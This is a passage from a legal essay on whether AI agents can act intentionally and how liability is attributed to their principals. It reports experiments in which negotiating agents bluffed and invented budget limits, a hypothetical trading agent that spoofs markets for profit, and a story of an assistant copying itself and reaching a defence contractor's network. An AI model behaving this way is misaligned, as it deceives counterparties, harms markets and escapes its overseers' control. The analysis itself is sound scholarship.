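Gervais and Nay agree with Ayres and Balkin that today's agents have no minds in the ordinary sense, but they do not think this settles whether an agent can act intentionally in law. Gervais is a law professor at Vanderbilt, and Nay is a fellow at Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, which published their white paper in May 2026. They propose that a court could treat an agent's purposeful conduct as intentional under a particular rule and then attribute it to the person or firm behind the agent.

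### Intent as a tool

Gervais and Nay argue that intent serves different purposes in different areas of law. In contract, it distinguishes binding promises from jokes and social arrangements. In criminal law, it grades blame. In tort, it identifies conduct that justifies wider liability, fewer defences and sometimes punitive damages. A court can make these distinctions without knowing what anyone felt, so Gervais and Nay would have it decide whether treating the agent's conduct as intentional serves the purpose of the relevant rule. The same conduct might count as intentional in tort but not in criminal law.

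They also separate three layers of the problem that are easy to confuse. Suppose an AI agent negotiates a lease for a tenant. *Status* concerns whether the agent could own the flat or sue the landlord. *Attribution* concerns whether its promise to pay the rent counts as the tenant's promise. *Governance* concerns whether its maker must carry insurance or keep logs. Intent belongs to the attribution layer, and a court can decide that the tenant owes the rent without deciding the agent's status.

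Others had reasoned from behaviour before Gervais and Nay. In *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals* (2005), Chopra and White offered a pragmatic account of when an artificial agent knows something and when its principal should count as knowing it too. In a 2011 book, they started from the intentional stance and went on to argue for the legal personhood of artificial agents. Gervais and Nay also reason from behaviour but do not adopt the argument for personhood.

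In *Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions*, Soh rejects the reasoning from behaviour. People tend to explain conduct by character, for example by calling someone who returns a lost wallet honest. Psychologists call the overuse of such explanations the fundamental attribution error. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65% of the volunteers gave what they believed were electric shocks of up to 450 volts to a protesting stranger. Many psychologists attribute this to the pressure of the situation, though later critics have disputed how Milgram presented his results. Soh thinks lawyers make the same error about AI systems, whose behaviour depends on what people have programmed and keep reprogramming. Soh was writing about the systems of 2022, and AI agents have since become much more independent, but the warning is still useful when an experiment seems to show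 that an agent is determined.

### The five factors

Gervais and Nay list five factors for deciding when to treat an agent's conduct as intentional. The first is autonomy and initiative, meaning the gap between what a person told the agent to do and what it did. An agent that is told to "negotiate the best available terms" and invents a new kind of discount shows more initiative than a program that sends out a fixed offer. The second is goal persistence, which an agent shows by adapting to obstacles while pursuing the same objective.

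The third factor, inducement of reliance, applies when designers build a system to inspire trust or emotional attachment, as the plaintiff alleged about a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. The fourth is opacity. If a company controls a system but cannot explain the system's behaviour, a court might draw conclusions against the company or accept weaker proof that the design led to the harm. The last is deployment context. The authors would accept a lower threshold for calling a system's behaviour intentional in finance, healthcare and education, or where children use the system.

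In *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, the lawyers Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) recommend the list of factors for organising claims and defences. They give the factors no weights and caution that the list is not yet a recognised legal test.

### Two experiments

Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to test whether AI agents show the behaviour from which courts infer intent. In the first, an agent had to build a working web server that checked its users' identity. The experimenters obstructed it with missing software packages, file permission errors, network port conflicts and a configuration that became corrupted halfway through. They ran fifty trials, randomly varied the order and severity of the failures, and logged the agent's reasoning and actions.

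The agent did not switch to a different goal in any of the fifty trials. When a command failed, it tried other methods and almost never just repeated the command. It sometimes changed programming language or wrote its own cryptographic code. In several of the trials where it gave up, it had still written complete code, but the injected failures kept the code from running. Oddly, the agent finished the job most often when all four kinds of failure were present. The paper suggests that it then abandoned the broken tools instead of trying to patch them.

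This evidence would count heavily against a human defendant, such as the shopper who tries one exit after another with an unpaid coat. But the agent, unlike the shopper, was given its goal, so its persistence through repeated sabotage may show only that it is obedient. The experimenters could have tested this by telling the agent to stop halfway through and seeing whether it carried on.

The paper also reports no control condition. An ordinary script that works through a list of fallback methods would be a good control, because it would never change its goal either, and few people would say that it intended anything. The sample is also small. If the agent's true rate of changing goals were 6%, fifty trials would still show no change about one time in twenty. The finding about severe obstruction is even weaker, because it compares subsets of those fifty trials and the paper does not give the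 completion rates.

In the second experiment, two AI agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times. One had instructions to minimise cost, maximise flexibility and obtain the source code. The other had to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template or a list of tactics. They reached agreement every time, usually in less than half the permitted rounds, and wrote terms that appeared in neither set of instructions. They also bluffed, opening with extreme demands and inventing budget ceilings and cost constraints.

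The bluffing is more relevant to intent than the persistence, because nobody asked the agents to bluff. But buyers often claim to have less money than they do, and a language model trained on human writing will have seen many examples, so the agents could have been reproducing a familiar script without any plan to deceive. Researchers could test this by varying whether a false budget would help and checking whether the agents still invented one. They could also give the two sides limits that cannot both be met. If the agents still agreed every time, their perfect record would look more like a habit of agreeing than skilled pursuit of a goal.

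The article does not name the model used in either experiment, so nobody can repeat the trials exactly. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, built and ran both experiments and did the preliminary evaluation of the results, with little human guidance. Gervais and Nay offer this as further evidence of autonomy, but it is also a reason to have a human check how the trials were scored.

*AI agents are becoming “intentional” from a legal perspective*, a Norm Ai company post by Nay, reports experts' scores of Anthropic's models for autonomy, persistence, signals of reliance or assent, and how far they departed from the prompt while still pursuing an intelligible objective. The average rose from 7.39 for Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, to 9.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Norm Ai has a commercial interest in the result because it builds legal infrastructure for AI agents. General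 competence also raises the score, since a model that gets better at long tasks will seem more persistent whether or not it has become more like a person who intends things.

The experiments do support the more modest claim that a firm deploying such an agent should expect it to look for ways around obstacles and should not be surprised if it bluffs.

### Authority

If a court treats an agent's conduct as intentional, it still needs a rule for attributing that conduct to someone. Gervais and Nay take the rule from agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others.

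An agent binds its principal when it acts with *actual authority*, which includes doing what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of a boss who hands over a document at 3 p.m., says it must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and picks up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant pays FedEx $150, although other services cost $100 and $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to use FedEx, even though the boss never mentioned it, because the job was urgent and the choice was reasonable, whereas chartering a helicopter would be harder to defend.

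A principal can also be bound through *apparent authority*, when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for it. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes a bar manager who tells a spirits distributor that she can agree to stock new products. Her word alone should not bind the bar, but the bar made her its manager, and distributors may reasonably assume that managers order drinks. Gervais and Nay argue similarly that a firm that presents a chatbot or purchasing agent as able to make deals should not be able to cancel a deal by saying that the AI exceeded its authority.

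Open Casebook explains that a principal is liable for torts an agent commits with actual authority and for torts the principal later ratifies, or approves. The principal is also liable if the agent uses apparent authority to commit or conceal a tort. Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for torts an employee commits within the scope of the job. Gervais and Nay argue that more autonomy for the agent should therefore mean more liability for the principal. Someone who delegates broad discretion takes the risk of how the agent uses it, and a firm usually understands its AI agent better than the people who deal with the agent do.

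An employer is not liable, however, for what an employee does while off on business of his own, which lawyers call a frolic. *Machines Without Principals* (Vladeck, 2014) applied this rule to HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, reasoning that HAL was no longer anyone's agent once it defied its instructions. *Acting with AI* (2026) also compares an AI agent's drift to a frolic, and proposes that courts use the log of the agent's exchanges with the user to find where it left the authorised task. The comparison will probably excuse few firms. An employee on a frolic is serving his own ends, whereas an AI agent that breaks the law to complete its task is serving its principal too zealously, and employers are already liable when employees do that.

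A more basic obstacle is that agency law may not apply to software at all. Under the American Law Institute's restatement of agency law, which Powell quotes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent and is, "at present", an instrument of the person who uses it. *AI as Agents* (2022) concludes that AI systems seem to need legal personality before agency law can apply to them. *Tort Law and AI* (2024) points out that an AI system cannot commit a tort, so there is no tort by the system for which an employer could be liable, and suggests creating that liability by statute. Gervais and Nay are therefore arguing by analogy, and a court would have to extend the existing rules to follow them.

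Other critics doubt that agency law can control AI agents. Kolt (*Governing AI Agents*, 2026) warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. Desai and Riedl would rely more on engineering, such as restricting the software interfaces through which an agent can act. These are good reasons not to manage an AI agent like an employee, but they don't affect the argument that its principal should be liable for what it does.

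It may be unclear who the principal is. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, treats this as a separate problem, since an AI system may have several principals. Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party controlled. Developers choose the training and objectives, deployers choose the setting and safeguards, and users decide whether to rely on the results. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, think that human and machine contributions are often too entangled to separate, and would replace tort law's inquiry into causes with strict or no-fault liability for enterprises. The entanglement is a serious problem when developer and deployer blame each other, but it matters less when a single firm chose the agent, instructed it and kept the profits.

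### Electronic agents

Contract law has dealt with a simpler version of this problem for a quarter of a century. By Mukherjee and Chang's count, every American state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used to initiate or respond to transactions without an individual's review. According to the Act's official comments, when machines make a contract, "the requisite intention flows from the programing and use of the machine". If a company's computer orders more stock when supplies run low, the order is the company's own act, just as if an employee had sent it.

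The Act also lets a customer who types 1,000 when he means 100 escape the order if the seller's system gave him no chance to correct it. He must report the error promptly, return or destroy the goods as instructed, and have gained no benefit from them. A company whose own electronic agent orders 1,000 by mistake must rely on its contract and the ordinary law of mistake, unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught the error.

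The Act's drafters reached these results by treating the program as a tool with no will of its own, while Gervais and Nay reach similar results by emphasising how much initiative an AI agent has. Both theories bind the company that ordered the stock, but they could give different results when an agent agrees to something that nobody programmed or expected. In the official comments, the drafters anticipated programs that would "act autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

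The Act is a weaker precedent outside contract law. A company sets up a purchasing agent to make purchases that bind it, so it has agreed to them in advance. It is a much larger step to say that a company that sets up a trading agent intends in advance whatever the agent later does.

### Does attribution make the agent a person?

Gervais and Nay argue that a court could find that an AI agent acted intentionally without in effect making it a legal person. The finding would apply to only one rule, whereas personhood has consequences across the law. Responsibility would stay with a human being or firm, so that "the AI is the means of attribution, not its target". The agent would also gain no right to own property, sue or claim constitutional protection.

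These replies seem right. The law of animals shows that a court can attach consequences to purposeful behaviour without creating a legal person. The owner of a dog he knows to be dangerous has to pay when it bites someone, but the dog acquires no rights or duties, and the court does not have to find that the dog intended anything. Gervais and Nay use the comparison to show that personhood is unnecessary, but it also suggests that artificial intent may be unnecessary. They answer that an AI agent differs from an animal because people designed its objectives. That is a good reason to hold those people responsible, but it does not show that a court needs to find intent in the agent first.

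Powell would accept legal personhood for autonomous systems, either directly or by letting them control a limited liability company with no human members. Gervais and Nay object that nobody can meaningfully punish or shame such a legal person, and that it would let the people who control it shift the blame. For example, a firm could put its trading agent in a company with no assets and leave the victims to sue that company.

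### Can a firm be guilty of an intent that nobody had?

Attribution normally assigns one party's mental state to another that did not have it. For example, when the Supreme Court upheld the New York Central's conviction over sugar rebates, the railroad's traffic manager had actually agreed to them. Contract law, by contrast, can find assent in outward conduct regardless of what anyone was thinking. Gervais and Nay need to combine these methods by constructing an intent from the agent's behaviour and then attributing it to the firm. Each step has precedents, but very few cases combine them.

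Treating an agent's conduct as intentional and attributing it to a principal is easier to accept in a civil case, where the court is mainly deciding who should bear a loss. Gervais and Nay themselves reject this approach in criminal law, saying that courts should resist attributing criminal intent to an AI system because punishment presupposes someone who can be blamed. They would instead prosecute people for recklessly deploying dangerous agents, or create endangerment offences that punish the deployment even if no harm follows.

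Their experiments are meant to help prove recklessness. As evidence accumulates that agents pursue goals persistently and deceive in negotiations, a firm that deploys one in finance or healthcare will find it harder to deny that it knew the risk. Such research would be good evidence against a firm whose engineers had read it. But recklessness requires that the defendant himself be aware of the risk, and a trader who has never heard of the experiments may not be. Knowing that agents sometimes find unexpected methods is also different from knowing of a substantial risk that this agent will commit a particular crime.

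Gervais and Nay add that a court might treat a failure to stress-test an agent as wilful blindness. But wilful blindness requires suspicion, and a firm that skips a test to save money may not have suspected anything.

### Signs of intent or reasons for liability?

Autonomy and persistence are plausible signs of purpose, since courts already rely on similar behaviour when they infer a person's intent. Opacity is not a sign of purpose, because a sealed random-number generator is completely opaque and pursues nothing. The vulnerability of users is not evidence of the agent's purpose either, because the same chatbot answer may be much more dangerous for a child than for an adult without being any more intentional.

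Inducement of reliance is a mixed case. Designers who deliberately make a chatbot seem affectionate so that people will keep talking to it have ordinary human intent. A plaintiff can prove that intent from their emails and design documents, without attributing any to the chatbot.

Gervais and Nay can answer that this objection assumes what they deny. They say that the factors justify attribution for a particular legal purpose and do not establish intent metaphysically. If intent is only a tool for allocating responsibility, any good reason for responsibility can count. This reply is consistent, but it makes the argument circular. Legislatures require intent because it is supposed to be a reason for liability. If a court finds intent because liability would be desirable, the requirement no longer restricts anything. A lower threshold in high-risk settings would be especially troubling in criminal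 cases, because prosecutors would need less evidence of intent when a conviction might bring a long sentence.

The law already has better ways to handle these considerations. Opacity can justify shifting the burden of proof in a civil case or requiring firms to keep logs, and users' vulnerability can justify a higher standard of care. A court could then decide whether the agent's conduct was purposeful from the first two factors alone.

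### The trading agent

The factors support treating the spoofing in the running example as intentional, though some of them do not concern what the agent was trying to do.

| Factor | The trading agent | Evidence of purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | High, because the trader asked only for profit and the agent found spoofing itself | Yes |
| Goal persistence | Repeats the pattern for weeks; stronger evidence if it changes tactics when the exchange blocks it | Yes |
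| Inducement of reliance | Other traders react to its orders, but nobody designed it to win their trust | Weak |
| Opacity | Low for an agent like Byrd's, with its table of estimated rewards; high for a large neural network | No |
| Deployment context | Finance, which the authors treat as high-risk | No |

Attributing the spoofing to the firm is then fairly simple. The firm told the agent to trade for profit, so the spoofing fell within the agent's task. Even an instruction to obey the law might not protect the firm, since similar instructions did not protect Hilton Hotels.

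In a civil case, a regulator could argue that the agent placed its large orders for the purpose of canceling them, and that this purpose counts as the firm's. To accept this, a court would have to stretch the word "agent" in the Commodity Exchange Act to cover software. Gervais and Nay's approach would probably not produce a criminal conviction for spoofing, because they would not attribute the agent's intent to the firm, and the recklessness they would substitute is not enough under the CFTC's interpretation of the ban.

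The careful firm that discovers the spoofing on the first evening and shuts the agent down would still be civilly liable for that day's orders, much as an employer is liable for the acts of a clerk it dismisses the same night. If the firm instead approved the spoofing after learning of it, a court might also find that it had ratified the earlier orders. The developer would not be liable as a principal, because the agent was trading for the firm. A claim against the developer would have to rest on its own choices in designing and training the agent.

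## The case for legal duties and mental states of the AI agent itself

Gervais and Nay look for purpose in an agent's conduct only so that a court can hold a person or firm responsible for that conduct. Other writers want the law to address the agent directly, but disagree about how. O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties and require people to build agents that obey those duties. Gabriel Hallevy, a criminal law scholar, would allow courts to convict an agent of a crime. Someone who accepts legal duties for agents need not accept criminal convictions for them, since a legislature can impose a duty without punishing the agent that breaks it.

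### Duties without rights

O'Keefe and colleagues worry about "AI henchmen", agents that serve their principals loyally and obey the law only when breaking it would hurt the principal's interests. A henchman is like a drug smuggler who obeys the speed limit because a traffic stop might expose the drugs. A law-following agent would refuse to break the law even if nobody could catch it. O'Keefe and colleagues think this difference matters most in government, because legal immunities often prevent people from suing officials or the state. They would start with the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law, and let an agent take some legal risks rather than expect it to obey every law perfectly.

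To explain how a machine could have duties, O'Keefe and colleagues introduce the idea of a "legal actor", an entity to which the law attributes some actions and on which it imposes duties. A legal person also has rights. They argue that having duties without rights is just as coherent as having rights with few duties, as a comatose patient does. If an agent can reason about the law and change its behaviour accordingly, legislators can require it to do so, whether or not it has any interests worth protecting. We don't blame an ordinary knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

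Slavery is an ugly precedent for duties without rights. The authors acknowledge this precedent and reject it as a model. They also concede that people may come under strong pressure to grant AI agents rights once the agents matter economically and socially.

The agent's duties set the standard that its makers and users have to meet, even though nobody would fine or imprison the agent itself for breaching them. Because people design AI agents, regulators need not rely on the threat of punishment afterwards. A developer could build an agent that refuses to commit fraud, much as a speed bump slows drivers without anyone issuing a ticket. Courts could also impose damages or fines on people who made or used a henchman, an agent that obeys its user even when told to break the law. In high-stakes settings, O'Keefe and colleagues would require anyone deploying an agent to show beforehand that it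 follows the law.

An agent that does general office work could break thousands of laws, and no developer could list them all in advance. A duty on the agent covers the whole body of law at once and changes whenever the law does. This answers the objection that the duty is redundant because a legislature could order developers not to build agents that defraud people. The duty's breadth is a good reason to draft the rule this way, but it doesn't show that the agent owes anything in a deeper sense, and most of the benefit would come from the requirement on its developers.

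### Establishing an agent's state of mind

Many of the legal duties that AI agents might be given depend on a mental state such as intent. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that an intention may largely consist of a plan or disposition to do what furthers an end and avoid what frustrates it, which an agent could have without having any experiences. They also argue that it may not matter whether an AI agent really has mental states, because lawmakers could choose whichever way of inferring or imputing them best protects people. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several ways to do this but aren't confident in any one of them.

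Courts could infer an agent's mental state from external facts, as they do with people. An agent might count as knowing anything someone gave it during the task, and perhaps anything that appeared often in its training data. Its instructions and the methods its developer used to steer it would be evidence of its intent. Such a rule is easy to apply but crude, since an agent that received a thousand pages of exchange rules may not have used page 600. But the law already accepts something similar for corporations, which it treats as aware of what is in their own records.

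Courts could also use an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning steps that many models produce before they act. If a trading agent wrote that its orders would push up the price, that would be good evidence that it "knew" they would. An innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence of innocence, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn against treating it as proof, because researchers have found that the written steps do not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

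Interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of AI models, might eventually provide better evidence of whether a model foresaw a consequence, which corresponds to knowledge, or treated it as a reason to act, which corresponds to intent.

The authors would probably let judges and juries combine all this evidence. But they suggest the final question could be whether the agent had "an objectively unreasonable attitude toward legal constraints and the rights of others". This standard sounds more like recklessness or negligence than intent. It would suit many offences, but it would remove the CFTC's distinction between intentional and reckless trading.

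If none of this works, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest dropping the mental element for AI agents. Their example is the offence of making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property, which requires a person to know the statement is false or be reckless about it. An AI agent can make a false statement whether or not it has a mind. It could therefore be guilty of "deceptive business practice*" if a reasonable person with the agent's information and cognitive abilities would have expected the harm. The asterisk distinguishes this offence from the human one. Legislators could go further and write a separate criminal code for AI agents.

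The starred offence, deceptive business practice*, uses an objective standard, like those Ayres and Balkin favour, but applies it to the agent's behaviour rather than to the care its makers took. It also avoids much of the usual objection to crimes without a guilty mind, that they punish people who don't deserve it, because nobody goes to prison for this offence.

### Hallevy's three models

Hallevy (2010), in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, set out three models of criminal liability, of which only the third holds the AI itself guilty. Under *perpetration via another*, a person who uses an AI system to commit a crime is guilty, much as an adult who sends a five-year-old to deliver drugs is guilty. Under the *natural-probable-consequence* model, a programmer or user can be liable for an offence they did not plan but should have foreseen, whether they were careless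 with no criminal aim or planned a different crime from the one the AI committed. Under *direct liability*, the AI system is guilty if it satisfies every element of the offence, both external (the conduct) and internal (the mental state).

Only direct liability could produce a spoofing conviction in the running example. The trader never meant to use the agent to spoof, so he did not perpetrate the crime through it. He may have been negligent, but negligence is not enough for spoofing. He also wasn't planning a different crime that the agent then departed from.

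Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, quote Hallevy's claim that there is "no substantive legal difference" between convicting a corporation and convicting an AI system. The comparison is weaker than it looks because most established rules attribute the guilty mind of an employee or director to the corporation, whereas Hallevy's AI system would need a guilty mind of its own.

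*AI Systems Under Criminal Law* (Lagioia and Sartor, 2020) examines how far an AI system can perform the forbidden act, have the required mental state, and possess the cognitive capacities needed for responsibility. The last requirement matters because an actor can meet the definition of a crime without being responsible for it. A five-year-old who takes a toy from a shop and means to keep it meets the definition of theft, but no court would convict her. Lawyers usually ask whether a defendant could understand that the act was wrong (a cognitive capacity) and sometimes also whether he could act on that understanding (a volitional capacity).

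Lagioia and Sartor apply their analysis to a real bot, the Random Darknet Shopper. According to Abbott and Sarch, the bot received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend in an online market, and a Swiss gallery displayed its purchases, which included Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The Swiss police seized the bot and later returned it with everything except the Ecstasy. The bot made the purchases, but if it shopped at random, as its name suggests, it is hard to say that it was trying to buy drugs. It is easier to attribute a purpose to the trading agent because it keeps returning to a profitable pattern, but it might still lack the capacities needed for responsibility. A simple learner like Byrd's cannot understand a prohibition, while a language model that can explain the spoofing ban and refuse to break it comes much closer to having those capacities.

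### When does an agent show disregard for the law?

Abbott and Sarch focus on hard AI crimes, for which no human is criminally to blame. In one example, two expert programmers write code for a self-driving car. Their contributions interact in a way that neither could reasonably have foreseen, and the car starts to steer into people wearing striped shirts. In other cases, thousands of people may have worked on the software, or each person's mistake may have been too minor to criminalise.

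Abbott and Sarch explain how the car could be culpable by relying on a theory that a person is culpable to the extent that their conduct shows insufficient regard for interests the law protects. The person's private feelings matter much less than their conduct. The theory also applies to corporations. If a company learns from its employees that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on as before, it has given too little weight to a reason the law recognises. Abbott and Sarch think an AI system could be culpable in the same way if its makers programmed it to take account of human interests and legal requirements, and it then acted inconsistently with them.

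They also suggest tests for particular mental states. Their test for purpose comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that someone who intends a result guides his conduct towards it. A driver who intends to hit a pedestrian watches where the pedestrian goes and steers after him, whereas a driver who merely foresees a collision does not adjust his course to make it happen. A court could therefore ask whether a self-driving car was looking for ways to make a collision more likely and was disposed to use them. Ashton and others have proposed formal definitions that could make such a test more precise.

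A result can be intended as a means to something else. Suppose the car hits pedestrians because they cast shadows and it drives more reliably with fewer shadows. Abbott and Sarch suspect that the collisions would still be intentional, just as a man who kills a relative for an inheritance kills intentionally.

On their account, knowledge is a set of dispositions. An AI system might know that a result is practically certain if it says so when asked, relies on the result in its plans, and changes those plans when it receives contrary evidence. Recklessness would require similar dispositions towards a substantial risk.

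The test for purpose is useful, but the account of disregard has a gap. An agent designed only to make money does not weigh the law at all. If culpability requires the ability to take account of legal requirements, a developer could keep its agents outside the criminal law by not giving them that ability. O'Keefe and colleagues want to create the opposite incentive.

### Is punishment worth it?

Abbott and Sarch argue that punishing AI is a coherent idea, but conclude that nobody should do it. They accept that it could have benefits. A court order to destroy an AI system would take a valuable asset from its owners, which would encourage other owners and developers to be careful. A conviction might also give victims some satisfaction and publicly condemn what happened to them.

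The drawbacks are larger. Courts would need expert evidence about how each system worked. Legislatures would have to work around the rule that a crime requires a voluntary act, and create some form of legal personality so that an AI system could stand trial. People might expect too much of machines that the state treats as responsible. Abbott and Sarch also fear "rights creep", in which an entity that starts with only obligations gradually gains rights, as American corporations have gained rights of speech and religion.

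Abbott and Sarch also pointed out in 2019 that there had been no prominent hard AI crimes, so there was little need for a radical response. This reason has weakened, since AI agents now do far more without supervision, but their other reasons still hold. They think less drastic measures could achieve most of the same benefits. They would make it a crime to design, test or monitor an AI system negligently. They would also designate a "Responsible Person" for each system, who would have statutory duties to supervise it and could face criminal penalties for neglecting them. For a commercial product, this would normally be the manufacturer or supplier. For other systems, it would be the owner, or the developer if there is no owner, or the user if nobody can identify the developer.

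### No capacity for blame or suffering

The most obvious objection to convicting an AI agent is that it cannot suffer. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined punishment as involving pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant. Abbott and Sarch emphasise "normally" because someone can be punished even if they welcome the consequences. Norway punished the mass murderer Anders Breivik by imprisoning him, although he wanted to go to prison to promote his politics. Abbott and Sarch also consider whether shutting down an AI system could be bad for it in the way that drought is bad for a plant. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought that plants can flourish or fail by the standards of their own kind, but Joel Feinberg denied that anything without beliefs or desires has real interests.

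The best reply from supporters of legal duties for AI agents is to separate conviction from punishment. Even if nobody can punish an AI system, a court might still declare that it broke the law in a way that showed disregard for other people. But this would benefit victims and the public, and a public inquiry could do much the same for them without a defendant.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues only from deterrence, so it avoids the question of suffering and does not require AI agents to be conscious. AI agents pursue goals, and some will cause harm without telling anyone if it helps them reach those goals. A competent agent will refrain if the legal sanction would set its goal back by more than the harm would advance it.

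Deterrence requires an agent that can anticipate the sanction. Byrd's agent could not have read about a fine, so it could learn to avoid spoofing only if someone put the penalty into its training, as Byrd did with the detector's score. Training an agent this way is design rather than deterrence. Abbott and Sarch similarly argue that punishing an AI system may be less effective than programming it to obey the law in the first place. The argument from deterrence is therefore strongest for capable, long-running agents whose makers have tried to control them and failed.

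### Nothing to fine

An AI agent normally owns nothing that a court could take. Arbel and colleagues propose to change this by creating the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property, make contracts and be a defendant. An AI manager would control a secure digital certificate and could give other agents limited permission to use it. Only actions taken with the certificate would count as the company's. The agents would need the company's money to achieve their goals, so they would have a reason to avoid losing it.

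A firm could still put its riskiest agent in an A-corp with almost no assets. Arbel and colleagues would hold the human owners responsible when they could reasonably have prevented the harm, but that does not help victims if the owners were careful. The proposal would work better with compulsory insurance or a minimum level of assets. Abbott and Sarch suggest a compensation fund like the American fund for vaccine injuries, which gets its money from a tax on vaccines.

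### A shield for the people behind the agent

If a court can blame the agent, its developer and owner will try to blame it too. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that calling the agent an actor describes more accurately what those people did, which was to create an actor and give it instructions. This is convincing for their own proposal, because there the agent's duty adds to human liability rather than replacing it. A breach of that duty is evidence against whoever was required to make the agent follow the law.

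Criminal liability for the agent is harder to defend. Abbott and Sarch consider it only where no human is to blame, but this limit gives every firm a reason to argue that no human was to blame in its own case. A prosecutor with limited time might also prefer an easy conviction of software to a long investigation of the people who built it.

### Which agent did it?

A person has one body, so a court usually knows whom to sentence. Arbel and colleagues use a story set in 2030 to show how much harder this is with AI agents. An AI assistant offers to improve someone's slow internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in models from other companies. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. Some of the models involved no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

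Arbel and colleagues distinguish *thin* identity, which connects an AI system's action to a human principal, from *thick* identity, which separates one AI agent from another according to its goals. Holding people liable requires only thin identity. Deterring agents also requires thick identity, because penalizing the wrong agent gives the responsible one no reason to change. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to provide thick identity over time. Agents that control money would share control only with agents that have the same goals, and A-corps that let in agents with conflicting goals would tend to fail. This prediction about future agents and markets may be wrong.

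Copying also makes some punishments pointless. Suppose the trading firm runs forty copies of its agent and the exchange catches one spoofing. Deactivating that copy achieves very little if the other thirty-nine have learned the same strategy. A regulator would want to withdraw or retrain all forty, which is more like a product recall than a punishment.

### Personhood and enforcement

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider "electronic personality" for robots as one way to handle civil liability. More than 150 experts signed an open letter opposing the idea. Abbott and Sarch note that legal personality need not include rights, and that an AI system could be a legal person with only obligations.

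The economist Shruti Rajagopalan argues in a 2026 paper that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, and that the real issue is enforcement. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, the law has recognised nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers. Each acted through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, can act without legal status, sometimes with no identifiable human responsible for them. Making such an agent a person would give a court a name for the case but no representative, assets or way to stop the agent.

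Rajagopalan considers agents that one firm builds and deploys, agents with a separate but known developer and deployer, and agents whose developer and deployer are both unknown. Agency law, products liability, enterprise liability, negligence and strict liability all fail for the last group, because there is nobody to hold responsible. Rajagopalan proposes a remedy that borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and lorries. It would require registration, identification, verification, proof of ability to pay, records of the agent's whole lifecycle and a means of suspending it.

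This argument is persuasive about anonymous agents, and it answers some of the worries about fines and copies, but it does not solve the problem of intent. In the spoofing example, everyone knows who the developer and the trading firm are, and a regulator could quickly suspend the agent, but no one intended to cancel the orders. Legal personhood would not supply that intent, since the trading firm is already a legal person and is not guilty under most of the established rules.

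### Was the trading agent guilty?

Under O'Keefe and colleagues' approach, the trading agent would have a duty not to spoof, and a law-following agent would not place an order that it already planned to cancel. An agent that makes explicit plans could check them for such orders. Byrd's agent did not make such plans, so its developer would need something like Byrd's detector to keep it within the law.

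If the agent spoofed anyway, a court could ask whether it had committed "spoofing*". The court would have to ask what a reasonable person with the agent's information and abilities would have expected. Simply deleting intent from the statute would not be enough, because honest traders also place and cancel orders. A language model that reads market news and can explain why prices move should have expected its large orders to mislead other traders. A reasonable person limited to Byrd's table of estimated rewards would not have known that other traders existed. The more sophisticated agent would therefore be guilty and the simple one would not, although both did the same damage.

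Any penalty would fall on the people required to make the agent law-following. But O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure when the law should impose that requirement outside the highest-stakes settings, so it might not apply to a private trading firm.

Under Hallevy's direct model, the agent itself is guilty of spoofing if a court finds that it intended to cancel the large orders. The test for purpose in Abbott and Sarch could support that finding, since the agent makes its money by keeping those orders from filling. Evidence that it moved or cancelled them faster when they were about to fill would make the case much stronger. Convicting the agent would still achieve little against the careful firm that found the spoofing on the first evening, because that firm has already shut the agent down.

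Abbott and Sarch would hold the agent's Responsible Person liable instead of the agent. Because the agent is a commercial product, that would be the developer, which could be guilty of neglecting its duty to supervise. This seems the wrong choice for a trading agent. The firm kept the profits and had the order records, so it could have noticed and stopped the spoofing much more easily than the developer.

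## How intent and goal-directedness are defined and measured

Gervais and Nay would have courts treat some of an AI agent's conduct as purposeful, and Hallevy would let them convict the agent itself. Under either approach, a court needs a test for purpose that does not depend on finding a mind, and computer scientists have proposed several. Some use a definition of intent to check whether an agent acted to bring about a particular result. Others measure goal-directedness, meaning how well a goal explains an agent's behaviour or how fully the agent uses its abilities to reach that goal.

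### The counterfactual test

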